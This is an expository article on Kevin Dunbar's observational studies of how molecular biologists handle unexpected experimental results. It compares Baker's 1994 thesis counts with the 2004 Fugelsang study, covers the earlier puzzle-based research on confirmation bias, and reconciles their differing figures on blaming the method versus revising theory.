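# How laboratory scientists treat unexpected results: what observers of working labs found

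## How the studies of working laboratories were done

When an experiment gives a result that nobody predicted, the scientist who ran it has to decide whether the problem lies in the theory behind the prediction or in the experiment. Philosophers of science have written about this choice for more than a century, mostly about how scientists ought to make it. Evidence of how scientists actually make it is much more recent, and a good part of it comes from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar (1956–2026), who spent a year in the early 1990s recording the weekly meetings of biology laboratories. He and his students then counted how the scientists responded to their results.

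When a result contradicts a prediction, logic alone cannot show whether the hypothesis is wrong or something else in the experiment is at fault. Suppose an immunologist thinks that a certain molecule lets immune cells attach themselves to an organ. She has an antibody that blocks the molecule, so she predicts that treated cells will not stick to a slice of the organ, but they do. Her prediction depended not only on the hypothesis but also on the antibody being active, the dose being high enough, the incubator being at the right temperature and the tube containing the cells named on its label. Conditions like these, which must hold for an experiment to test its hypothesis, are called auxiliary assumptions. From the failed prediction, she can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false.

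The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics tests a whole group of assumptions at once, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Scientists can narrow the search by running controls, which are parts of an experiment that provide a comparison or show that the method works. An immunologist, for example, might try her antibody on cells that she knows it blocks. But that control rests on assumptions of its own, and at some point she has to stop checking and make a judgment.

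### What psychologists believed before Dunbar

Most psychologists who studied this kind of judgment gave puzzles to non-scientists, and they concluded that people reason poorly. They called the fault confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's hypothesis and ignore evidence that conflicts with it. They judged reasoning by the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to prove their own hypotheses false.

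The best-known demonstration is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960. The experimenter's rule is that three numbers must be in ascending order, but the subject is told only that 2-4-6 fits the rule. The subject proposes other triples, learns each time whether they fit, and announces the rule when she feels sure. People typically guess something like "numbers going up by two", try triples such as 8-10-12, get a yes every time, and announce their guess, which is wrong.

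Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that ought to fit a hypothesis is usually sensible rather than a bias. Dunbar's graduate student Lisa Baker covers their objection in a review of this literature in her McGill University master's thesis, *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994). Such tests fail in Wason's task because the guess, "numbers going up by two", is narrower than the rule, "ascending numbers". Every triple that goes up by two is also ascending, so no such test can get the answer "no". If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two", testing 3-5-7 would have immediately shown that the guess was wrong. Klayman and Ha thought that in real problems the guess might more often be broader than the rule, or only partly overlap with it.

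Wason's task tests how people look for evidence. Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney studied what people do with contrary evidence once they have it, which is closer to the immunologist's problem. Their subjects had to work out the rules of a small universe simulated on a computer. In the 1977 version, most of the subjects who got unambiguous contrary evidence moved to a new hypothesis, as Popper recommended. In a more complex 1978 version, most subjects kept their hypothesis, and the researchers concluded that they had discounted or disregarded the evidence. The second result became better known, although Dunbar later reexamined the 1978 data and found that some subjects had revised their hypothesis or dropped it for a while.

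Another experiment in Baker's review is closer to Duhem's problem. In 1986 Gorman told some of his subjects that the feedback on a rule-discovery task might contain errors, though it never did. Among subjects he had told to try to disprove their guesses, those who believed errors were possible found the correct rule less often, partly because they dismissed contrary feedback as error and partly because they spent their time double-checking it.

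Other researchers had reached roughly the opposite view, predicting that scientists pursue awkward results rather than ignore them. Kulkarni and Simon wrote a computer program, KEKADA, to reproduce the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who in 1932 noticed that a mixture containing the amino acid ornithine produced more urea than he had expected. Krebs investigated the surprise at once, and it led him to the urea cycle. Kulkarni and Simon gave the program a rule for pursuing surprises, which they regarded as crucial to the discovery. As Baker pointed out, nobody had yet systematically studied the scientists themselves.

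Dunbar had several reasons for doubting that the puzzle experiments could stand in for science. Scientists work in groups, while the experimenters tested individuals. Most subjects were not scientists, the problems were not scientific, and a subject could finish in a short session without knowing anything about the topic. In *How scientists think* (1997), Dunbar adds that the links between hypothesis, experiment and data are straightforward in these tasks. When Wason's experimenter answers "no", the guess is wrong, whereas a laboratory scientist who gets an unexpected result might suspect the antibody or the incubator. Such a task can therefore show whether people give up a refuted hypothesis, but it can hardly show how they decide whether a hypothesis has been refuted.

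He wanted psychologists both to run controlled experiments on reasoning and to record how scientists reason as they work, using each method to check the other. He called the first method in vitro and the second in vivo, terms he borrowed from biologists, who use them for studies of cells in a dish and of the living organism. In *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, Dunbar and Blanchette later applied this approach to scientists' use of analogies.

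### A year in four laboratories

Dunbar picked molecular biology because it was important, well funded and in the middle of a run of discoveries. After consulting several scientists, including a Nobel laureate, he identified six world-renowned laboratory heads at one US university. All six agreed to take part, and he chose four. His chapter does not name the university, but according to an obituary in *The Transmitter*, he did the work during a sabbatical year at Stanford.

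| Laboratory | Postdocs | Graduate students | Technicians | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 5 | 4 | Immunology, including autoimmune disease |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | How genes control traits in an unusual bacterium |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | How two kinds of parasite code their DNA and RNA |
| D | 4 | 6 | 2 | How genes of HIV let the virus enter its host |

He spent the first four months mostly getting to know the laboratories. He stayed in them during the day, sat in on meetings, interviewed people, and read grant proposals and drafts of papers. He was looking for the moments when new ideas appeared, and he found many of them in the weekly laboratory meeting. There, one member presents recent results, and the head, postdocs, students and technicians question the results, suggest other interpretations and propose new experiments.

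He then built the study around those meetings. Before each one he interviewed the presenter about the current hypotheses, what the data seemed to mean and what the next step would be. He recorded the meeting on audio or video tape. Afterwards he interviewed the presenter again to see whether the discussion had changed anything, and he also asked the head of the laboratory for their view of the project. The same people presented several times over the year, so he could follow a project from one meeting to the next. By the end he had data on 19 projects. He had chosen projects that were just starting, so neither he nor the scientists knew which would succeed. Two of the four he followed in Laboratory A led to discoveries, and he recorded one of these on tape as it happened.

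Dunbar taped laboratory meetings because scientists could not later remember how they had reasoned, and their notebooks left out many of the steps. He asked the postdoc behind the taped discovery how it had come about, first a week later and then after one, three and nine months. The postdoc never recalled the analogies that people had made at the time, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. Dunbar (1997), in *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning In Scientific Laboratories*, reports that in some cases scientists interviewed just two days after a meeting had already forgotten key parts of their reasoning, and that the transcripts surprised them. People also think aloud in meetings without a psychologist asking them to, because they have colleagues to convince.

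### How the coders sorted results and explanations

Transcribers with a background in molecular biology typed up the tapes. Coders then worked through the transcripts one statement at a time, where a statement was roughly a clause with its verb. Baker's thesis covers four meetings of Laboratory A. She grouped consecutive statements in which someone reasoned about one result into a "reasoning block", and counted the blocks to measure how much attention the result received. She also coded whether each block tried to make theoretical sense of the result, explain it away, or do neither.

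She used a mechanical test to decide whether a hypothesis was new. She broke each proposed mechanism into an actor, an action and a recipient, as in "X cells / bind to / brain tissue". A hypothesis counted as new if the speaker changed one of the three and kept the other two, nobody had suggested it earlier, and the field did not already accept it. This test is cruder than a biologist's judgment, but another coder can apply it in the same way.

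The most important coding classifies the result of each experimental condition as expected, unexpected or exploratory. A result is expected if it matches what the presenter predicted, for example that an antibody would stop the cells from binding. It is unexpected if it differs from the prediction in kind or size. In the discovery that Dunbar taped, the postdoc expected immune cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart and cells that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both types in both places. A result is exploratory if the scientist made no prediction. One of Baker's presenters, for example, was sure that some member of a class of molecules was involved in binding and tried several to see which.

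Dunbar's group used "inconsistent" in two ways. For Baker, an inconsistent result is one that conflicts with the scientist's hypothesis, and not every unexpected result does. If a scientist thinks a molecule makes cells grow and expects 20 to 30% growth from past experience, growth of 150% is unexpected but consistent with the hypothesis. If the hypothesis says that an antibody should prevent all of the binding and it prevents only some, the result is both unexpected and inconsistent. Dunbar's chapter describes inconsistent results as different in kind from the prediction, but half of the results that Baker classed as inconsistent differed only in degree. Ten years later, in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein, Green and colleagues, including Dunbar, called any result that went against the scientists' predictions inconsistent. Their category is therefore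 closer to Baker's "unexpected" than to her "inconsistent", so comparing the two sets of numbers by label is misleading.

Fugelsang and colleagues also sorted the explanations that scientists gave for such results. In a method explanation, scientists attribute the result to how the experiment was done, such as incubating at the wrong temperature. In a theory explanation, they accept the result as real and account for it with an existing or revised theory. The group that found immune cells in the wrong organs gave a theory explanation. Everyone had assumed that a single mechanism both brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there, but the group proposed two separate mechanisms. It could instead have given a method explanation, such as contaminated samples. In the 2004 count, scientists' first response was much more often a method explanation than a theory explanation.

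### Limits of the design

Dunbar sought out elite laboratories led by scientists famous for innovative work, and he thought their willingness to take on risky projects set them apart. Risky projects presumably produce more surprises than routine ones, and perhaps also people with more practice in handling them, so his findings may not apply to ordinary laboratories. He had some evidence that they apply more widely, since he saw similar reasoning in biology laboratories elsewhere and among doctors discussing patients. By 1997 his group had studied eight laboratories at two universities, with more than 50 hours of transcribed meetings.

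The published counts draw on much less than that. Baker's four meetings had only two presenters, and she included one of them because he had made an important discovery. According to Dunbar, he and Baker chose Laboratory A because it had obtained many expected and unexpected results, so its share of surprises can't be generalized to other laboratories. Baker also warned that her observations lacked the independence that standard statistical tests require, because she counted a single exchange about two results once for each. Fugelsang and colleagues used 12 meetings, four from each of three laboratories. They describe small groups working on bacteria, parasites and viruses. This roughly fits Laboratories B, C and D but rules out A, which had 22 postdocs. The 1994 and 2004 counts therefore almost certainly differ in the laboratories they cover as well as in their definitions.

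Hindsight may also have affected the recorded predictions. Baker took them from Dunbar's interviews with presenters, from remarks during the talk and, in a few cases, from later recollection. Presenters usually had their data by the time of the interview, and people who already know a result may remember having half expected it. Outsiders also cannot easily check the coding against the biology, because Dunbar had promised the laboratories anonymity and changed the names of diseases and mechanisms.

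The tapes covered only meetings, and Baker assumed that scientists did some of their theorizing elsewhere, alone or in conversation with one colleague. Presenters also chose what to show, which matters more for the study of error. If a run failed on Monday and worked on Tuesday, it may never have come up at the meeting, so the transcripts may leave out some of the surprises that scientists blamed on the method and fixed at the bench.

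## How often results are unexpected and which ones get attention

Unexpected results were common in the meetings that Dunbar taped, even though presenters could leave failed runs out of their talks. In the four meetings that Baker analyzed, two presenters reported 16 experiments covering 70 conditions. A condition is one treatment within an experiment, such as giving the cells a particular antibody, with its own result. The result matched the presenter's prediction in 22 conditions and did not in 27. Baker classed the other 21 as indeterminate because the presenter had made no prediction or because Baker could not establish what it had been. About two-thirds of the experiments had at least one unexpected result.

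That is nearly seven surprises per meeting, though theorists had tended to think of surprises as rare. Kulkarni and Simon's program, for example, had a rule that put pursuing a surprise ahead of every other goal. Baker pointed out that this rule seems to be based on the assumption that surprises are fairly uncommon. A scientist who followed it in this laboratory would have had little time for anything else, and each follow-up would have produced more surprises.

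### Two versions of the count

In his 1997 chapter, Dunbar describes the same four meetings and the same 70 conditions, but he gives different figures.

| | Baker's thesis | Dunbar's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 22 | 22 |
| Unexpected | 27 | 18 |
| Indeterminate or exploratory | 21 | 30 |
| Unexpected, as a share of all conditions | 39% | 26% |
| Unexpected, as a share of conditions with a known prediction | 55% | 45% |

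Dunbar does not explain the change, but a later step in Baker's analysis suggests a reason. She tried to determine which of the 27 unexpected results contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, but could do so for only 18. For seven of the others, the presenter had no hypothesis about that condition, and she could not code the remaining two. If Dunbar moved these nine into the exploratory category, 27 becomes 18 and 21 becomes 30, which are his figures. Like Baker, he also splits the 18 into eight results that fitted the hypothesis and ten that did not. This is an inference, and Dunbar may be reporting a fresh round of coding, since he mentions two independent coders, but a fresh round would be unlikely to produce the same numbers.

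If the inference is right, the thesis has the better figure for how often results surprise scientists, because people can predict a result without having a hypothesis about it. Six of the seven results without a hypothesis came from control conditions, where a presenter may know from experience what normally happens and so be surprised when something else does.

The chapter also keeps Baker's figure for attention to all 27 results, so dividing it by 18 overestimates how much discussion each surprise received. It mentions six experiments where the thesis has 16, which looks like a slip.

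### Where "more than half" comes from

People who cite Dunbar's work often report that more than half of scientists' results are unexpected. In Baker's data, the share is above half (55%) only if the indeterminate conditions are excluded. The 2004 study by Fugelsang and colleagues supports the claim better, because 223 of its 417 results (53%) went against the scientists' predictions. Given the differences between the two studies, the similarity of their percentages may be partly luck.

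The claim reached the public in two forms, one about experiments and one about data. Dunbar told a conference that more than half of the *experiments* discussed in his recordings had produced unexpected results, according to Times Higher Education. He was still at McGill University then, so he was probably not drawing on the 2004 paper. The better-known form comes from Lehrer (2009), a *Wired* article titled *Accept Defeat*. As quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, Lehrer writes that more than 50 percent of the researchers' *data* was unexpected, and that the figure exceeded 75 percent in some laboratories. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, *Better Science Through Failure*, refers to "experiments" instead of "data".

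The share of experiments with a surprise will usually be higher than the share of results that are surprising, because an experiment with four or five conditions has four or five chances to produce a surprise. In Baker's meetings, about two-thirds of experiments had a surprise, while 39% of results were surprising.

The figure of 75 percent is harder to trace. Neither Baker's thesis nor Dunbar's chapter reports a share that high for any laboratory. The number may well have come from Dunbar, since Lehrer interviewed him and he had recordings from more laboratories than he had published counts for. Without a count to support it, though, the figure should not be treated as a finding.

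### How much attention surprises received

Baker counted the presenter's reasoning blocks about each result and separated those offered unprompted from those that answered a colleague. She also counted interactions (exchanges started by someone other than the presenter) and the reasoning blocks and new hypotheses from the rest of the group.

| Measure | 22 expected results | 27 unexpected results | Statistically significant? |
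|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter's reasoning blocks | 43 | 164 | Yes |
| – unprompted | 34 | 87 | Yes |
| – prompted by the group | 9 | 77 | No |
| Interactions | 23 | 176 | Yes |
| Other members' reasoning blocks | 4 | 91 | No |
| Presenter's new hypotheses | 0 | 19 | Yes |
| Other members' new hypotheses | 0 | 22 | Yes |

On average, presenters produced about two reasoning blocks for each expected result and six for each unexpected one. More than half of the blocks about unexpected results were unprompted, so the presenters were not just responding to pressure from colleagues. Most of the reasoning tried to explain the surprise theoretically rather than dismiss it. Exploratory results seemed to get more attention than expected results and less than unexpected ones, though Baker did not test this.

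The difference of 4 against 91 was not significant, although 43 against 164 was, because Baker used the Mann-Whitney test. This test ranks all 49 results by how much attention each received and then compares the average ranks of the two groups. A result with 38 reasoning blocks counts only as the top rank, however far ahead of the others it is. Most results of either kind drew little or no reasoning from the rest of the group, but a few unexpected ones drew a great deal, so the totals are very different even though the typical results are much alike.

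According to Baker, between four and ten of the 27 unexpected results received most of the attention. Results that prompted more interactions also tended to prompt more new hypotheses, with a correlation of about 0.9. A sample page from Baker's coding file lists one condition with 64 interactions, 61 reasoning blocks and 17 new hypotheses. This was probably one of the 27, in which case it accounts for more than a third of all the interactions about them.

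The significance tests deserve little weight because the 49 results were not independent observations. Baker counted some exchanges more than once, and discussion of one result tends to extend to related results and leave less time for others. Only two people presented at the four meetings, so the tests can't show that immunologists in general give more attention to surprises, but the differences in these meetings were large.

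Baker also cautions that an expected result gives people little reason to propose a new mechanism, so the zeros for new hypotheses in the "expected" column are not very informative. The more useful figure is that 14 of the 27 unexpected results led to at least one new hypothesis, from the presenter or someone else.

### Which surprises the scientists pursued

Baker looked for what separated the 14 surprises that led to new hypotheses from the 13 that did not. She considered whether scientists are more likely to pursue a surprise that contradicts their hypothesis. Eight of the 10 contradictory results led to new hypotheses, compared with four of the eight that were unexpected but fitted the hypothesis. She also considered whether scientists care less about surprises in control conditions. Four of the 11 surprises in controls led to new hypotheses, compared with 10 of the 16 elsewhere. Neither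 difference was significant on its own, but a clearer pattern appeared when she combined the two factors.

| Unexpected results that led to new hypotheses | Outside control conditions | In control conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the hypothesis | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Fitted the hypothesis, or could not be classified | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |

All six of the results that contradicted the hypothesis and came from outside the controls led to new hypotheses, compared with eight of the other 21. The difference was significant, but Baker made this comparison after the two simpler ones had failed, and six results from two presenters is a small sample.

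The pattern makes sense. One presenter expected a certain molecule to protect mice from radiation, and it protected them much better than he expected. He could investigate why or carry on with his plans, because the result didn't contradict his hypothesis. Scientists don't have that choice when a result does contradict their hypothesis. Surprises in controls often don't contradict a hypothesis either, because scientists often have none about the controls. But Baker warned that neglecting these surprises could easily backfire. If the control was there to show that the method worked, a surprise in it may mean that the main result is wrong too.

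Baker suggested several other rules from watching particular cases, without counting how often they held. One was that scientists seemed to notice results that were unusual for them. One presenter measured how well a molecule protected mice, so his surprises were usually differences of degree, such as 70% of the mice surviving when he had predicted 90%. The other was looking for the molecule that makes immune cells bind to tissue, and his surprises were usually differences of kind, such as binding caused by a molecule he had not suspected. Each tended to focus on the type of surprise he rarely got.

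Attention also depended on whether anyone could make sense of the result. Some surprises left everyone in the room with nothing to say, and no one proposed a hypothesis, but others plainly contradicted a long-standing assumption in the field, and people began theorizing at once.

A scientist's own aims also affected which results got attention. One researcher did not pursue a result with broad theoretical implications very hard because he wanted to find a cure for a disease. Baker thought that practical considerations mattered too: how much reputation or money a discovery in the area would bring, how likely the follow-up was to succeed, and whether the only available methods were very expensive.

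Dunbar told *Wired* that scientists can't pursue everything, but "they often choose badly", a remark quoted in Today on the Interwebs' *Accept Defeat* (2010), a blog post of excerpts from the article. Baker was more cautious. She acknowledged that a neglected surprise might be a missed discovery, but thought that concentrating on a few might be the best strategy when there are so many. Her data can't settle this. To show that scientists choose badly, someone would have to find out what caused the 13 surprises that led to no hypotheses.

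In his chapter, Dunbar adds that how scientists respond to a surprise depends on when in a project it occurs and what it contradicts. He distinguishes the core hypotheses of a field from auxiliary hypotheses, which a scientist proposes to get a particular experiment to work. Early in a project, scientists ignored surprises that contradicted only an auxiliary hypothesis but focused on those that contradicted a core one. Later, they attended to both. Dunbar presents this as a recent analysis and gives no numbers.

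It is also hard to reconcile with Baker's statement that the scientists very rarely ignored an unexpected result completely. Perhaps he was using "ignore" more loosely, or had included other laboratories by then. Still, the pattern is plausible. At the start of a project, the procedure may not work reliably yet, and a small surprise is hardly worth investigating. After months of work, the scientist knows what the procedure normally does, and more of her conclusions depend on it.

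### Students in a simulated genetics laboratory

Dunbar noticed that the surprises scientists ignored resembled those that subjects face in psychology experiments, where everyone is at the start of a project and nobody has a core theory at stake. He had run such an experiment before the laboratory study and reported it in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989). He gave students a real problem from the history of biology and watched what they did when their first idea failed.

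The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes to break down the sugar lactose, but only when lactose is present. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how. Certain genes inhibit the enzyme-producing genes, and the inhibition stops when lactose arrives. Dunbar studied 20 McGill undergraduates who had taken one introductory biology course and knew nothing about gene regulation. He first used a computer to teach them a different mechanism, activation, in which one gene switches others on. He then gave them three new genes, I, O and P, and asked them to discover how these controlled enzyme production. They could remove genes, add a second chromosome and choose how much lactose to supply, and they thought aloud as they worked.

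In this version, I and O inhibited enzyme production and P did nothing. All 20 students first guessed that one or more of the genes switched production on. If so, removing the right gene should have stopped production, but production never stopped. Removing P made no difference, and removing I or O led to a large amount of enzyme. A bacterium without the I gene made 876 units however much lactose it got, even with none. This was a strong clue to inhibition, but students could see the full evidence only by running an experiment without lactose.

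The students reacted to the failure of their prediction in three ways:

- Six went on looking for an activator and lowered their standard of evidence. They had expected no enzyme when the controlling gene was missing, and now they settled for *little* enzyme. Output was lowest without P, so they concluded that P, the gene with no function, was in control. Each of them had run at least one experiment that disproved this. None tried an experiment without lactose, which seemed pointless to someone looking for activation.
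- Seven searched systematically for some combination of missing genes that would stop production. They ran more experiments than the first group and covered more of the possibilities, but no such combination existed and they gave up.
- Seven set out to explain the surprise. They asked why there was so much enzyme without I or O, and why the amount of lactose had stopped mattering. This led them to try experiments with no lactose, and five of the seven discovered inhibition.

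Nobody in the first two groups discovered it. The successful students did not work significantly longer or run significantly more experiments than the others, so effort does not explain their success. But the students chose their own approach, and those who chose to explain the surprise may just have been better at this sort of problem.

Dunbar's second study deals with part of that objection. He suspected that the goal of finding an activator was keeping students from thinking about anything else, so he made the goal achievable by changing the P gene to switch production on. He left I and O as inhibitors and gave the new problem to another 20 students from the same population. The mechanism was now more complicated, yet 14 students discovered inhibition, compared with five before, and they took 38 minutes on average instead of 60. Eleven of the 14 found the activator first and then turned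 to the results it did not explain.

Dunbar concluded that what looks like confirmation bias comes from the goal people are pursuing rather than from attachment to the hypothesis. The second study supports this, but the students in it had better evidence as well as a goal they could reach, and the evidence could also explain the result. Removing P now stopped production altogether, so the students could see what a missing activator looks like and compare it with the results for I and O.

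Goals seem to have mattered in the immunology laboratory too, where the researcher who wanted a cure did not pursue a surprising result of theoretical interest. But the students, like Wason's subjects, did not have to consider experimental error, because the simulated bacteria always behaved as Dunbar had programmed them to.

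## Blaming the method first

Unlike the students in Dunbar's simulated laboratory, working scientists can't trust every result they get. When a result goes against their prediction, they usually suspect the experiment first. The main evidence for this comes from *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, the 2004 study by Fugelsang and colleagues. Baker's thesis seems to contradict it, because she found that scientists rarely tried to explain surprises away.

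### What happened to 223 unexpected results

Fugelsang and colleagues analyzed 12 meetings covering 28 projects and 165 experiments. Of the 417 results, 223 went against the scientists' predictions. For each of these, Fugelsang's team recorded whether the scientists explained it by the method or by theory.

One of the laboratories worked on HIV, and a researcher there wanted to know what fills a four-base gap in the viral DNA. The researcher proposed two candidates, an enzyme from the host cell and the virus's own enzyme, reverse transcriptase. In a hypothetical experiment, the researcher disables reverse transcriptase with a drug, expecting the gap to stay open, but it closes anyway. A theory explanation would be that the host's enzyme fills the gap. A method explanation would be that the drug had lost its strength.

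| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results against the prediction | 223 | 53% of 417 |
| Method explanation at first | 196 | 88% of 223 |
| Theory explanation at first | 27 | 12% of 223 |
| Results the scientists followed up | 154 | 69% of 223 |
| Results that came back | 84 | 55% of 154 |
| Theory explanation after coming back | 51 | 61% of 84 |
| Method explanation after coming back | 33 | 39% of 84 |

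The scientists first blamed the method for nearly nine in ten unexpected results. Interviews after the meetings suggested they did so largely because they knew how often experiments go wrong.

The scientists followed up most of the results, 154 in all, by repeating the experiment, changing the method or running similar controls in other experiments. In 84 cases the unexpected result came back, and by then theory explanations outnumbered method explanations 51 to 33.

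Fugelsang and colleagues describe this as a dramatic increase in theory modification, from 12% to 61%. "Modification" is too strong, because they counted an explanation as theoretical whether the scientists revised a theory or turned to an existing one. Some of the 51 results may not have changed any theory. It is safer to conclude that the scientists had come to accept these results as real.

The two percentages also describe different groups of results. The 12% is a share of all 223, while the 61% is a share of the 84 that came back, and the published figures don't show how the scientists had first explained those 84. If all 27 early theory explanations were for results that later came back, the share within this group rose from 32% to 61%. If none were, it rose from zero. Either way, the scientists must have switched from method to theory explanations for at least 24 results (51 minus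 27), but the shift may have been as small as 29 percentage points rather than 49.

Scientists who went on blaming the method for the 33 results weren't necessarily being stubborn. Some faults recur, as when a contaminated reagent spoils the second run as well as the first. The published figures combine follow-ups that reused the original method with those that changed it, so they can't show how many of the 33 results persisted after a change of method.

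### What the count leaves out

Fugelsang and colleagues do not say what became of the 69 results that nobody followed up. The scientists had explained at most 27 of these with a theory, so they must have blamed the method for at least 42 and, as far as the count shows, done nothing further. They therefore left between 21% and 35% of the 196 results they blamed on the method without follow-up.

The scientists may have had innocent reasons for not following up a result. The fault may have been obvious, such as an incubator that was switched off, or the project may have ended. They may also have checked the result later. The count covers only four meetings per laboratory from a year of weekly meetings, and the authors don't explain whether they looked for follow-ups elsewhere in Dunbar's records. But the paper doesn't rule out that some of the 69 were genuine effects that the scientists dismissed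 too soon.

The paper also doesn't report what the scientists concluded about the 70 results that did not recur. These may have been errors, but a real effect can also fail to recur if the follow-up goes wrong or the effect is weak. The figures therefore can't show how often the scientists were right to blame the method.

The paper reports that the scientists gave little scrutiny to the 194 results that matched the predictions and typically went on to the next planned experiment. It doesn't count the checks on these results, so it's impossible to say how much more often the scientists doubted an unexpected result than an expected one.

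The coding may also make the discussions look tidier than they were. Each of the 223 results has exactly one type of explanation, since 196 and 27 add up to 223, but Fugelsang and colleagues don't say how they classified a result that drew both types or neither. They also sort all 417 results into consistent and inconsistent, with no category for exploratory results.

### Baker's count of explaining away

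The scientists gave surprises extra attention, but Baker saw that they might have been discussing them only to dismiss them. The psychologists Chinn and Brewer had listed seven ways in which people respond to data that conflict with their theory, from ignoring the data to giving up the theory. Baker grouped three of these as explaining away: rejecting the data, excluding them as irrelevant to the theory, and reinterpreting them so that they fit.

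She coded a block of reasoning as theory building if the speaker used the result to propose a biological mechanism. She coded it as explaining away if the speaker tried to discount the result, for instance by arguing that the experiment rested on a false assumption or was done badly.

| Goal of the reasoning block | About the 22 expected results | About the 27 unexpected results |
|---|---|---|
| Building theory | 33 (70%) | 161 (63%) |
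| Explaining away | 9 (19%) | 18 (7%) |
| Neither | 5 (11%) | 76 (30%) |
| Total | 47 | 255 |

These figures cover everyone at the meetings. Dunbar reprints some of them in his 1997 chapter as the presenters' reasoning alone, but this must be a labeling mistake, because by Baker's count presenters produced 114 of the 161 theory-building blocks about unexpected results and their colleagues the other 47.

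Only 7% of the reasoning about unexpected results tried to explain them away. Baker contrasted this with Gorman's experiment, where the mere possibility of error led people to dismiss contrary feedback. She pointed out that errors are always possible in a real laboratory, yet these scientists rarely attributed inconsistent results to error. This is hard to reconcile with a study in which scientists began by blaming the method 88% of the time.

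The scientists also explained away some of the results they had predicted. A remark that Dunbar quotes from one of the four laboratories suggests how this can happen. Someone had apparently taken the sight of ten molecules as a sign that an experiment was working. The experiment used the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA over and over. A colleague objected that a monkey will eventually type Shakespeare, meaning that so many attempts were bound to get something right by chance.

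Explaining away made up 21% of the reasoning about expected results and 10% of the reasoning about unexpected ones, excluding blocks that did neither. Baker found this difference statistically significant, though only just, and her observations were not independent. The comparison reverses when counted per result, with 0.4 blocks of explaining away for each expected result and 0.7 for each unexpected one. The scientists explained away surprises slightly more often, but they also theorized about them so much more that explaining away became a smaller share of the conversation.

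Baker's sample probably exaggerates how much scientists theorize, because it includes a meeting where a discovery occurred, and a single result seems to account for 61 of the 255 blocks. But that can't be why the scientists so rarely explained results away. Even if all 61 blocks were theory building, removing them would raise explaining away to only 9% of the remaining blocks.

### Why the two counts disagree

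Fugelsang and colleagues don't discuss the difference or cite Baker's thesis, although Dunbar was involved in both studies. He may not have seen any conflict. According to a summary of his 1995 chapter in the blog post *How real science labs work* (2014), he advised researchers to note surprising results and use them to generate new hypotheses. But while he was still at McGill, he also rejected the idea that a single result can make scientists revise their thinking, according to Times Higher Education.

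Much of the gap could come from what each study counted, because the same behavior could produce both headline figures. Fugelsang and colleagues classified each result by one type of explanation, given when the result first appeared, whereas Baker counted everything anyone said about it. Suppose someone in Baker's meetings had responded to each of 24 of the 27 unexpected results with one remark blaming the method, and nobody had mentioned the method again. Fugelsang and colleagues would have recorded that the scientists blamed the method for 89% of the results, while Baker would have recorded that 24 of 255 blocks, or 9%, were about the method.

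This can't be the whole answer, because Baker found only 18 blocks of explaining away. Even if each were the first response to a different result, they would cover only 18 of the 27 results, or 67%. At least six of the 24 method explanations would have to be among the 76 blocks she coded as neither building theory nor explaining away.

That is plausible, because the two studies defined their categories differently. In the 2004 study, any attempt to find a problem with the method counted as a method explanation, but Baker counted it as explaining away only if the speaker used it to discount the result. If a scientist wondered about the incubation temperature because she wanted to fix the experiment, her remark might well have been coded as "neither". But the difference in definitions isn't enough on its own either. Even if all 76 "neither" blocks had been about the method, method talk and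 explaining away together would still make up only 37% of the reasoning, compared with 63% for theory building.

The scientists themselves may also have behaved differently. Baker studied Laboratory A, while the 2004 sample was probably B, C and D, judging by the size and research of its laboratories. The match isn't perfect, because the 2004 paper reports three to five graduate students per laboratory, while B, C and D had between two and six. It also counts 28 projects, although Dunbar followed only 19 in all four laboratories, so it may define a project more narrowly.

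If B, C and D are the right laboratories, more method explanations should be expected from them because, according to Fugelsang and colleagues, many of their experiments were meant to develop and test new methods. The head of Laboratory D, for example, invented a genetic technique while Dunbar was there. When a scientist tries a new technique and gets a strange result, the obvious conclusion is that the technique doesn't work yet. There may be no biological theory at stake, so it would be misleading to call this a reluctance to change theories. Fugelsang and colleagues don't say how many of the 196 method explanations came from experiments of this kind.

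However, these laboratories also did plenty of theorizing. Dunbar reports that at one talk in the HIV laboratory, a postdoc presented five sets of findings and drew 11 conclusions from them about how the virus works. His colleagues narrowed three of the conclusions, broadened one, replaced two and rejected one. Dunbar doesn't say how many of the findings were unexpected.

The timing of the meetings may also have mattered. Unlike Baker, Fugelsang and colleagues separated the first appearance of an unexpected result from its recurrence. If Baker's presenters had already repeated some of their experiments before the meeting, they would have questioned their methods in the lab, where no one was recording them. In the 2004 figures, scientists gave theoretical explanations for recurring unexpected results 61% of the time, so a sample with many such results would contain many more theoretical explanations.

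The differences in counting and definition could together account for the gap, and studying different laboratories probably contributed. The two findings are therefore compatible, but this doesn't show that both are true of the same scientists. The simplest way to find out would be to check only the first reasoning block about each of the 27 results in Baker's files. Neither study reports having done this.

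### What blaming the method can mean

A scientist who says "maybe the incubator was too warm" might be making a guess she intends to test, giving a reason to repeat the experiment, or giving a reason to ignore the result. The 2004 study counts all three as method explanations.

Scientists can test a guess about a specific fault, because if they are right, the surprise should disappear once someone corrects the fault. Baker prints part of one such discussion. A presenter had found immune cells in the brain, and the head of the laboratory wanted to know how they got there. A colleague suggested that the animal might carry a mutation. The presenter doubted it, partly because of someone else's experiments, and thought the explanation had more to do with which molecules the cells were producing. The head asked whether he would want to repeat the experiment with a normal strain, and he said yes.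 Baker's file lists the mutation idea as an "artifact", next to the theoretical ideas about how the cells got in. Judging by its code, this was the result that drew 61 reasoning blocks, so the group kept theorizing even though someone suspected a fault in the animal.

Scientists also guess at faults because they want the experiment to work. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory he observed. Ten of the analogies were meant to fix an experiment. When an experiment went wrong, someone would recall a similar one and suggest borrowing a step from it.

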